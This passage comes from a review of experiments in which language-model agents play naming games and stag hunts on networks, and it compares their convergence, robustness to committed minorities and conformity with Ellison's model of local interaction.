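|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralized | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralized | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralized | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if more than one letter remained. The 190 rounds for centralized networks with long memories therefore measure how long clusters took to fix on different letters, not how long everyone took to agree. Longer memories left more letters in use on both kinds of network, and centralized networks kept more letters than decentralized ones. With a memory of five, pairs matched 91.5% of the time on decentralized networks and 90.6% on centralized ones.

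A simple calculation suggests why longer memories help clusters keep their own letters. Suppose an agent has two neighbours inside its cluster and one outside that always uses a different letter. If the agent remembers two interactions, there is a 56% chance that the outside letter appears in them at least as often as the cluster's letter. If it remembers ten, the chance is 21%. With a short memory, a couple of chance meetings can be enough to spread a letter from one cluster to the next.

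This separation makes coordination harder for the agents that link clusters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents on many of the shortest routes between others matched their partners less often than the rest of their network did. This gap appeared in all eight networks and was smallest when agents had a memory of two. Agents whose neighbours were also linked to each other did better, especially with longer memories.

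Different conventions can coexist more easily here than in a stag hunt. An agent with three neighbours keeps its letter if two of them use it, whereas a stag player in the running example needs all three to play stag. A cluster of agents that could keep its own letter might therefore still stop playing stag.

### Best response or following the majority

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two learning rules. Under fictitious play, an agent expects its partner to choose each letter as often as past partners did, and it favours the letter with the highest expected payoff. Under the reward-based rule, it favours the letter that has given it the highest average payoff. Both rules used only the interactions in the agent's memory and allowed for some randomness.

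Fictitious play fitted better than the reward-based rule at every memory length, and its advantage was largest when agents remembered only two interactions. The two rules differ most clearly after a mismatch. Suppose an agent plays M and its partner plays J. Fictitious play gives the agent a reason to try J, because its partner just used it. With the reward-based rule, the agent learns only that M failed, so it has no more reason to try J than any of the eight other letters it hasn't tried.

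These agents are closer to Ellison's players than to Q-learners because they know the payoffs, see what their neighbours did and can respond without having tried the new action themselves. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' data, a Llama 3.1 agent with a single mismatch in its memory switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time, and one with a single match repeated the matching letter 99.4% of the time. With longer records, however, language models react more slowly than players who remember one period.

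We cannot tell from the naming game whether agents use the payoffs. When all matches give the same payoff, the best response is to copy the most common letter, and an agent that ignored payoffs and followed the majority would do the same. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) left rewards and any goal of agreement out of the prompt, and their populations still agreed on a label.

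*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) provides further evidence of conformity, from groups of 20 to 500 agents choosing between two opinions. Agents running Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini were more likely to choose an opinion when more of the group held it, and the probability followed an S-shaped curve. The curve has the same form as the logit rule, with the size of the majority in place of the difference in payoffs.

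The two explanations predict different choices in a stag hunt. If six of an agent's last ten partners hunted stag, a majority follower would hunt stag too, but a best responder in the running example would choose hare, because six tenths is below the threshold of three quarters. The good fit of fictitious play is therefore encouraging for Ellison's model but doesn't show whether these agents weigh risks as his players do.

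### Where the mistakes come from

Ellison's players err at a fixed rate whichever convention they follow, but Llama 3.1 agents deviated more often from one convention than from the other. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' data, agents that had matched twice on M, the strong letter, chose Q next 0.1% of the time. After two matches on Q, they chose M 1.1% of the time. Bergin and Lipman showed that such differences in error rates can change which convention is stochastically stable.

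Part of a language model's randomness comes from its sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less common in its output. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, tested whether a higher temperature simply raises the mistake rate, using 150 well-mixed agents and three small models. They kept the classical Naming Game but let a language model decide whether the listener accepted the speaker's word.

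The effect of temperature depended on the model. Higher temperatures slowed agreement among Llama 3.1 8B agents, because they more often dropped their whole list of words for one they didn't know. Temperature made little difference with Mistral 7B. Phi-3 14B agents agreed sooner at higher temperatures. At the lowest temperature, they still had about seven words in use after 90,000 interactions. They often failed to accept words they already knew, and their lists grew to more than 30 words each. Experimenters therefore need to measure how often agents depart from a convention, because they can't infer it from the temperature setting.

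### Up to 100,000 simulated agents

Running a language model for every choice takes too much computation in large populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, instead recorded the probability that a model would choose each of two words given every possible memory. With up to five remembered interactions, there are only 1,365 possible memories. Simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities closely matched the behaviour of agents running on the model itself.

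In these experiments, larger well-mixed populations chose the strong word more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in small populations and every run in the largest. Above a certain size, which varied from two agents to about 10,000, every population that agreed on a word chose the same one. Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that such an outcome is no longer a norm in their sense, because similar groups can't end up with different words. But the weak word can still be stable if a population starts with it, so these runs show which word agents choose when they start with empty memories, not necessarily which word would last longest.

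Passaro and colleagues put the same simulated agents on networks, using policies from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, eleven word pairs, and 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared well-mixed populations with random regular networks of degree four and two networks with unequal degrees. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement on every network. In 40 of those 42, the same word won most runs on every network.

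Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When the options were "she" and "he", "she" won every well-mixed run with 5,000 or more agents, but on the random regular network "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The effect grew with population size, so chance doesn't explain it. Local interaction can therefore reverse the outcome, though it rarely did so.

Networks had a larger effect on speed. With three of the four models, well-mixed populations agreed fastest and those on random regular networks agreed slowest. QwQ agents with four neighbours took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as well-mixed ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Llama agents showed no consistent pattern, and the order was reversed for three word pairs.

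Keeping the same neighbours causes part of the delay. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all links before every interaction, agreement typically came 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. Fixed neighbours can agree on a different word from the rest of the population, and these local agreements take time to break up. People seem to have the same difficulty. In a 2015 experiment by Centola and Baronchelli, well-mixed groups reached a single convention, but groups on rings and on random networks of degree four did not.

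### Why slower agreement does not contradict Ellison

Ellison found that local interaction speeds up change, while sparse networks slowed most of these populations down. The two results are compatible because Ellison measured how long a population takes to leave a convention that everyone already follows, while Passaro and colleagues started their agents with empty memories and measured how long they took to first agree.

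Ellison's players would also agree sooner in a well-mixed population if they started at random. In the running example, everyone in a large well-mixed population would play hare from the next period, while on a ring hare needs several periods to spread through the remaining runs of stag players. Everyone in a well-mixed population responds to the same overall shares of stag and hare, which speeds up the first agreement but slows later departures from it.

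Two word pairs, "young"/"old" and "more"/"less", come closer to Ellison's comparison. With either pair, large well-mixed populations of Llama agents got stuck in a mixture of the two words and could leave it only through chance fluctuations. The table shows the average number of rounds before they agreed, where each round has as many interactions as there are agents.

| Words | Agents | Four neighbours each | Well-mixed |
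|---|---|---|---|
| Young, old | 100 | 38 | 187 |
| Young, old | 200 | 51 | 2,160 |
| More, less | 100 | 42 | 955 |
| More, less | 200 | 87 | 188,700 |

Doubling the population multiplied the time to agreement by about 12 for one word pair and about 200 for the other when the population was well mixed, but at most roughly doubled it on the network. With "young" and "old", even 100,000 agents with four neighbours each agreed after a median of 79 rounds. The contrast is similar to the one between Ellison's ring and his well-mixed population, although here the agents started from a mixture of words instead of a convention. Reshuffling the links removed the network's advantage completely, so the advantage depended on agents meeting the same neighbours again. However, populations of 5,000 or more never agreed on "more" or "less" on any network.

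### How firmly a convention holds

Passaro and colleagues tested an established convention by filling the agents' memories with one word and planting agents that always used the other. They looked for the smallest share of planted agents that overturned the convention in at least half the runs. On the most uneven network, with 10,000 agents, the median share was 3% when the planted agents occupied the hubs, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. Planted agents have more influence at hubs because hubs take part in about 12 times as many interactions as the agents with the fewest neighbours.

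When the planted agents had random positions, the result depended heavily on the model and on which word was already established:

| Model | Established word | Median share needed, four neighbours each | Median share needed, well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 13% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42% | 44% |
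| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 31% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% |

As Ellison's theory would suggest, conventions were easier to overturn on the sparse network with GPT-4o and Phi-4, and so were QwQ's weak words. But 12% of 10,000 agents is 1,200, far more than the two neighbouring hare players who can convert Ellison's whole ring. Occasional mistakes would also have less effect than planted agents, because a mistaken word fills only one of the five places in a partner's memory, while a planted agent repeats its word at every meeting.

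This setup is a hard test for contagion because random regular networks have almost no clustering and neither word has a payoff advantage to help it spread. Passaro and colleagues also placed their agents by degree or at random, while Ellison's argument starts from a few agents next to each other. Planting a small group of linked agents on a ring or lattice would test contagion more directly.

The weak words of Llama 3.1 were especially fragile. Populations that started with "short" switched to "tall" without any planted agents, even when they were well-mixed. By contrast, a well-mixed population of 10,000 of Ellison's players would almost never leave a convention by chance. "Short" was probably never a stable convention for the Llama agents, because they tended to drift away from it even when their memories were full of successful matches.

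### Tests with newer models

The evidence on networks comes from old models. The four models that Passaro and colleagues used all appeared in 2024 or early 2025, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran their games on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is about as old. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model, it made the same choice as Gemini 95% of the time. That suggests a similar decision rule, but small differences in choices can add up over a whole run.

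Newer comparisons show that models still differ widely. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) covers twelve models. Those that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple programs in the classical naming game. For seven models, the researchers could estimate the share of planted agents needed to overturn a convention. It was 20% for two models and 30% or more for the other five, all outside the human range of 21% to 25%. For two further models, no share the researchers tried was enough.

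Minegishi and colleagues tested recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, in well-mixed populations that combined stronger and weaker models from the same family. Each model had its own meaningless label, which filled its agents' memories at the start. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. When 12 agents running on a larger Claude model met 12 running on a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the time.

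Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how strongly a model amplifies the majority in its memory. If 60% of the remembered labels are the same, a model that doesn't amplify the majority repeats that label 60% of the time, while one that amplifies it strongly does so much more often. The larger open-weight models amplified the majority more, so they gave up their own label more slowly. In this game, the best response is to choose the majority label every time, so larger models may behave more like Ellison's players than smaller ones do.

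Longer memories also slowed agreement among these newer models. When the number of labels each agent remembered doubled, the agents needed roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as many interactions to agree, probably because each interaction replaces only one label in one agent's memory.

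## Language models playing stag hunts

Unlike the naming game, a stag hunt can distinguish best responders from agents that copy the majority. Language models have played stag hunts in several recent experiments, but most of these experiments differ from Ellison's model in who affects whose payoff.

### Where a model's choice comes from

A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so its choice depends on its training, how the prompt describes the game, and the past rounds in the prompt.

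Models with different training can behave very differently in the same game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, with neutral letters in place of action names. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Part of that gap may come from their opponents, since Opus played only against fixed strategies. Cooperation also changed between generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% among small OpenAI models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. The 38 games include two stag hunts, but Affonso's coordination score combines them with four other games, so it doesn't show how often each model chose stag. Still, upgrading a model might change which convention agents prefer, even if the payoffs and the network stay the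 same.

A single line in the prompt can also change a model's choice. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, described a small grid to a model and asked it to pick a target. Catching the stag together was worth 5 points and a hare was worth 1, so stag was worth trying if the partner was at least 20% likely to help. In their example, the model answered "Stag", but it answered "Hare" when they added only the line "You are risk averse".

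Text about past games can have a similar effect. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four agents play several short games before a ten-round public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute. After each short game, another model wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts. These groups earned 154 tokens per agent on average, compared with 251 for groups that played the same games but received neutral advice, such as "Consider your options carefully". The lessons summarised how cooperation had failed in the short games, and many agents predicted that it would fail again in the longer one.

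### What plays the part of mistakes

Ellison's players make rare, independent mistakes. In language models, some of the randomness comes from the sampling temperature. The stag hunts below used temperatures from 0, where output is almost deterministic, to 1.

Agents rarely choose an action that contradicts their written reasoning. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found such slips in 29 of 12,600 decisions, or 0.2%. An agent is more likely to abandon stag because it reads the record and concludes that stag is too risky than because it slips.

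Such departures are correlated, because agents that run the same model and read the same record tend to reach the same conclusion. If identical agents on a ring all remember ten rounds of stag and run at temperature zero, they will either all keep playing stag or all switch to hare together, so no border forms between stag and hare players. To reproduce Ellison's mechanism, an experimenter would have to raise the temperature, mix different models or insert mistakes deliberately.

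### Four agents and one word each

Madmoun and Lahlou also had four agents play a stag hunt in which each agent got 10 points if all four chose stag. If anyone chose hare, the stag hunters got nothing. An agent that chose hare always got 3. If each partner independently plays stag with probability p, stag earns more on average than hare when 10p³ is greater than 3, or when p is above 67%. Against three partners who choose at random, stag averages 1.25 points and hare 3, so hare is the safer choice even though all four agents earn more if they all choose stag.

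But it cannot reproduce Ellison's contrast between a ring and a well-mixed population. A single hare player ruins the hunt for the other three, so one mistake makes best responders abandon stag even when everyone plays everyone. If all four revise together, they return to stag only if they all play it by mistake at the same time.

The agents ran on Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Their cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each could first broadcast one non-binding word to the group. Groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them. Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern for GPT-4o and o1-preview, which never cooperated without messages and coordinated perfectly with them.

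Messages are a plausible cause of this change. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so an agent gains nothing by promising stag and then hunting hare. A broadcast can also move everyone from hare to stag in the same round, whereas Ellison's players can all switch at once only by making mistakes at the same time.

However, the prompts also differed in wording. When agents couldn't send messages, the researchers asked them to think about "the risk of coordination failure". When they could, the researchers first asked each agent for a word that would help it coordinate with the others. Some of the increase may come from this difference. People don't always need messages in such a game. In the Karlsruhe groups of three whose members earned their lowest payoff, people chose stag 85% of the time, although it also required everyone to take part.

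### A ring that limits messages

El Mir and colleagues used the same payoffs and one-word messages to test what happens when agents see only some of the messages. On a ring, each agent saw the words of two neighbours. On a star, one central agent saw every word and the others saw only the central agent's. The prompt described these limits in only some trials. Each condition had 20 trials of five rounds, run at temperature zero.

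| Messages shown | Did the prompt describe what agents could see? | Rounds in which all four chose stag | Individual choices of stag | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 70% | 82% | 7.6 |
| Ring | Yes | 5% | 35% | 2.4 |
| Star | Yes | 0% | 24% | 2.3 |
| All | No | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Ring | No | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Star | No | 80% | 88% | 8.4 |

Agents on the undisclosed ring always chose stag, so losing a message did not by itself stop them from cooperating. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents told about the ring are reacting to uncertainty about what the unseen player will do. When the researchers replaced some of the models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents on the undisclosed ring still chose stag 96% to 100% of the time.

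The comparison changes more than the agents' knowledge of the ring, though. In the undisclosed conditions, the researchers also removed the number of players from the prompt and hid the past actions of unseen players. An agent on the ring could therefore believe it was in a group of three. Stag would then be the better reply if each partner played it with at least 55% probability, rather than at least 67%.

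Another condition suggests that telling agents the number of players affects their choices on its own. With the ordinary prompt, which gave the number of players and showed every message, all four agents chose stag in 77% of rounds. When the prompt left out the number but still showed every message, all four chose stag in every round.

The prompts that described the network also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" This question probably doesn't explain the collapse by itself, because agents who saw every message still reached stag in 70% of rounds. It may have affected agents more when they knew they could not see someone's message.

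Agents who knew about the ring did not settle on the safe convention either. They averaged 2.4 points, less than the 3 that each could have guaranteed by hunting hare. Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but Mixtral and DeepSeek did so only 7% and 8%. With two partners who so rarely hunted stag, Llama and Qwen should almost always have hunted hare. Their choices are hard to explain as best responses, and five rounds may have been too few for them to adapt.

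This ring also differs from Ellison's. It limits whose messages an agent sees, but the agent's payoff still depends on all three other players, not just its two neighbours.

Agents did move somewhat away from stag in the ordinary-prompt trials, choosing it 98% of the time in the first round, 91% in the second and 85% in the fifth. Best responders would have left stag faster, because after a round in which one agent hunted hare, the other three would all have switched.

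### Ten agents watching one another

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, studied a network that controls what agents observe. Ten agents running the small model Qwen2.5 7B at a temperature of 0.7 played 20 rounds without exchanging messages. Each agent got 20 if all ten hunted stag, 12 if it hunted hare, and nothing if it hunted stag when any other agent didn't.

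This is a much harder test than the four-player hunt. Stag is the better reply only if each partner's probability p of choosing it is more than 94%, because 20p⁹ must be more than 12. Against partners who choose at random, stag averages 0.04.

After every round, agents learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had chosen hare. After the first round, the researchers added as many as 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions. They scored each group by summing its payoffs, weighting later rounds slightly less. By our calculation, a group that always hunted stag would score 2,566, and one that always hunted hare would score 1,540.

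Groups without links averaged a score of 2,082 and fully connected groups averaged 2,408, but the number of links had no significant effect. Among networks with 40 links, the arrangement of the links had no significant effect either. Two tight clusters joined by a bridge scored 2,536, and three other networks scored about 2,430. These averages could hide different outcomes, since an average of 2,082 could come from some groups settling on stag and others on hare.

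These agents often hunted stag, although doing so required far more confidence in their partners than cooperating did in the four-player game, where groups of four different models never cooperated without messages. The payoffs therefore cannot explain the difference. Using ten copies of one model may have helped, just as having two models from the same family helped in Madmoun and Lahlou's study.

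The prompt may also have pushed the agents towards stag, since it included the statement that when the group coordinates on stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". Ilami and Heydari required all ten agents for a successful stag hunt because the model coordinated too easily under every other requirement they tried. The model's readiness to hunt stag could lower scores. In one set of runs with 25 links, agents received most of their information late, and the average score was only 1,247. A group can score below 1,540 only if some agents hunt stag unsuccessfully. However, this average did not differ significantly from that of groups that received the same amount of information evenly over time.

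Ilami and Heydari used individual choices to estimate how an agent's next move depended on the previous choices of agents it could and could not observe. An agent was an estimated 66 percentage points more likely to play stag if all the agents it observed had played stag instead of hare. The choices of unobserved agents had almost no effect.

A best responder would not distinguish between hare hunters it can see and those it can't, because every agent knew how many others had hunted hare, and an unseen hare hunter ruins the hunt just as a visible one does. These agents seem to have copied the agents they could see. Such copying can spread a convention along a network, but it doesn't give hare the advantage it has among Ellison's players. If each agent follows the majority of those it observes, a border between stag and hare has no tendency to move in either direction.

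### When reports are unreliable

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) changed some agents' actions after the agents had chosen. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and all agents in a group ran on the same model. In the main game, a stag hunt succeeded if at least three of five agents took part. Each stag hunter got 4 if the hunt succeeded and nothing if it failed, while an agent that chose hare always got 2. Agents chose in turn and could see the reports of those who had already chosen.

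Stag is the better choice when the chance that at least two of the other four agents will join in is above 50%. This happens when each of them chooses stag with a probability of more than about 39%. If the others choose between stag and hare at random with equal probability, the average payoff is 2.75 for stag and 2 for hare. Liu and colleagues call all-hare the risk-dominant outcome, but by this test stag is both safer and more efficient. The required probability would rise to 61% if four agents had to take part, and to 84% if all five had to.

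For each chosen agent, the simulator reversed every action, both in the public record and in the game itself. The other agents did not know which reports it had changed. Liu and colleagues then counted how often the hunt would have succeeded under the agents' original choices and how often it actually did:

| Agents with reversed actions | Success under original choices | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
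| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse therefore came directly from the simulator reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses four of them, only one agent hunts stag. If all five choose hare, the same reversals make four agents hunt stag, and the hunt succeeds. The result is a poor guide to which convention the agents prefer.

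In the original choices, an agent that saw only stag reports in the public record was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that saw only hare reports. A rule that chose stag whenever the share of visible reports that were stag reached the required probability matched 83% of choices across all the games, but only about 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's choices. This is some evidence that most of the models consider the required probability, but agents in the main game chose stag so often that a simple preference for stag would probably match many of the same choices.

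The prompt encouraged such a preference by asking agents to "help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium". El Mir and colleagues instead asked each agent to maximise its own score. The reversals also differ from Ellison's mistakes because they affect the same agents every time. If an agent keeps choosing stag and the simulator keeps reversing its action, it looks like a permanent hare player, much like the planted agents in the naming game.

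### Pairwise payoffs on a network

In all these hunts, an agent's payoff depends on the whole group. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) comes closer to Ellison's setting because its agents play a separate two-player game with each neighbour. Two stag players get 5 each and two hare players get 1 each. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3.

R + S is 5 and T + P is 4, so stag is risk-dominant as well as efficient, and the threshold share is one third. These agents therefore cannot show a preference for a safe but inefficient convention. They chose stag 52.7% of the time in isolated pairs. Best responders who expected that rate from their partners would all choose stag.

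The agents' personalities are a likely explanation. Qiu gave each Llama 3.2 3B agent one of 16 personality types, and types described as guided by feeling chose stag more often than those described as guided by thinking. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of agents, cooperation was 49% with personalities and 7% without them. Removing the record of past rounds left cooperation at 49%. If agents barely react to past rounds, no convention can spread through their responses to each other.

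Across four networks of 50 agents, cooperation in the stag hunt ranged from 51% to 59% and was highest on a network where everyone had four neighbours. Qiu suggests that high clustering helped cooperative groups survive there, but that network had the lowest clustering of the four, at 0.09. A ring where everyone has four neighbours has a clustering of 0.5. Unlike Ellison's players, the agents could choose a different action for each neighbour.

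*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) does require each agent to choose one action for all its neighbours, and it adds up the payoffs, as Ellison does. It also replaces some of the language models with agents that always choose at random. But the game is a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which green is never the better reply. An agent earns 7 from green and 10 from brown against a neighbour who plays green, and nothing from either against a neighbour who plays brown.

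None of these experiments has language models play pairwise stag hunts on a ring, but this last design would need only a small change. If brown always paid 5, the game would be a stag hunt with green as stag and a threshold share of five sevenths. An agent with two green neighbours and one brown neighbour would earn 14 from green and 15 from brown, so a best responder would choose brown, while an agent that follows the majority would choose green.
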